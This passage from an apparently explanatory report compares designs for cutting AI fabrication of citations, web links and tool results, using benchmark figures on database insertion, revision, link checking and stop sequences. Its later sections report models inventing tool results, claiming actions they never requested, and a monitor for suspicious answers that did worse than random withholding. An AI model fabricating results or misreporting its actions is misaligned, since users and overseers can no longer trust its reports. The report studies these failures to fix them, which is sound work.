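|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
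| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of insertion. When given DBLP results, the model left out details such as DOIs and page numbers but never gave false ones. Access to the database therefore removed the false details, and insertion filled in the missing ones. The test favours the tool because every paper was in DBLP and the correct entries also came from there. A researcher in another field would need a different database and would probably see more failed searches.

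Another design has the model write a BibTeX entry and then revise it against a database record. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this on 931 papers with three models that could search the web. Revision raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 percent and made 0.8 percent of the correct details wrong. When two of the models searched, looked up the record and wrote the entry in one process, they made 4.8 percent wrong.

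That comparison isn't quite fair, because the software in the separate revision step looked up each paper using the address, DOI or title stored in the benchmark, whereas the model in the single process had to find the paper on its own. In the single process, 11.1 percent of lookups found nothing. Rao and Callison-Burch also built many of the correct answers with the same lookup tool, which probably makes both designs look better than they would in ordinary use.

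### One reference under two designs

In one of Szeider's examples, a researcher's draft mentions "BERT (Devlin paper from 2018)". BERT is a language model that Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google described in a 2018 preprint and a 2019 conference paper. Suppose the researcher asks an assistant for the reference, and the assistant can search a database.

| Step | Model types the entry | Software inserts the entry |
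|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The model may look for another Devlin paper | Same risk |
| Search | If the search fails, the model may write an entry from memory | If the search fails, the software has nothing to insert |
| Choose a record | The model may choose the preprint when the researcher wants the conference paper | Same risk |
| Pass on the choice | The model may drop an author, omit the pages or give the conference paper the year 2018 | The model may give the wrong key, which causes an error or brings up another paper |
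| Create the entry | The typed text becomes the entry, with any mistakes | The software copies the record, with any mistakes in the database |
| Print the citation | The model may put it after a claim the paper doesn't support | Same risk |

Having software insert the reference prevents errors from typing it or recalling it from memory. The remaining errors are harder to notice, because a reference to the wrong paper is still complete and accurate. The software can make these errors less likely by accepting only keys that the current search returned, and by showing the researcher the title, authors and version before it prints anything. It can't tell whether the paper supports the sentence, so someone still has to read the relevant passage.

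### Correcting web addresses

There is no single database of web pages from which software could insert addresses, so the software has to test each address after the model proposes it. As reported earlier, Rao and colleagues reduced the share of dead links to below 1 percent for three models by giving them a link checker.

The exact final rates are uncertain. For GPT-5.1, the headline figure is 0.6 percent, but a more detailed breakdown lists 0.6 percent of addresses as dead and another 1.8 percent as probably invented. The breakdown may include addresses that the model proposed and later replaced, which would explain the difference.

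The models may also have improved partly by citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question in the larger survey without the checker and 11 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 28 to 18. The size of the drop is uncertain because the surveys used different numbers of questions and may have counted addresses differently. Checking also takes time. Claude averaged four rounds of correction per question, and GPT-5.1 averaged two and a half.

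### Ending the model's turn at the tool call

The harness in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* accepted invented results when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in one response. This kind of flaw is the easiest to fix. The developer can set a stop sequence, such as the label that introduces a tool result, so that the software cuts off the model's output when that text appears. The harness should also run any pending call before it accepts a final answer. It can then add the real result to the transcript, with a signed receipt if outsiders need to verify it.

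This requires one more request to the model for each tool call. Gurram publishes no comparison of fabrication rates before and after the repair, so the repair's effect is inferred from how the failures arose. A model can still misreport a result it has received or claim an action it never requested.

The same harness also gave the models the tools' names but not their parameters' names, and GPT-4o-mini sent at least one invalid call in 79 of 175 runs. Listing the parameters is an easy fix that should prevent many of these failures and so give the models fewer occasions to invent a result.

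Filtering out suspicious answers afterwards is a poor substitute. The monitor that Gurram tested on unexplained numbers also withheld answers after repeated tool errors. For GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers and reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8 to 32.8 percent. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced it to 37.1 percent. When Gurram rescored the runs against the logs, the monitor did worse than random withholding. Of the 186 tasks on which it withheld answers, the model got 100 wrong without the monitor, while a random 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers.
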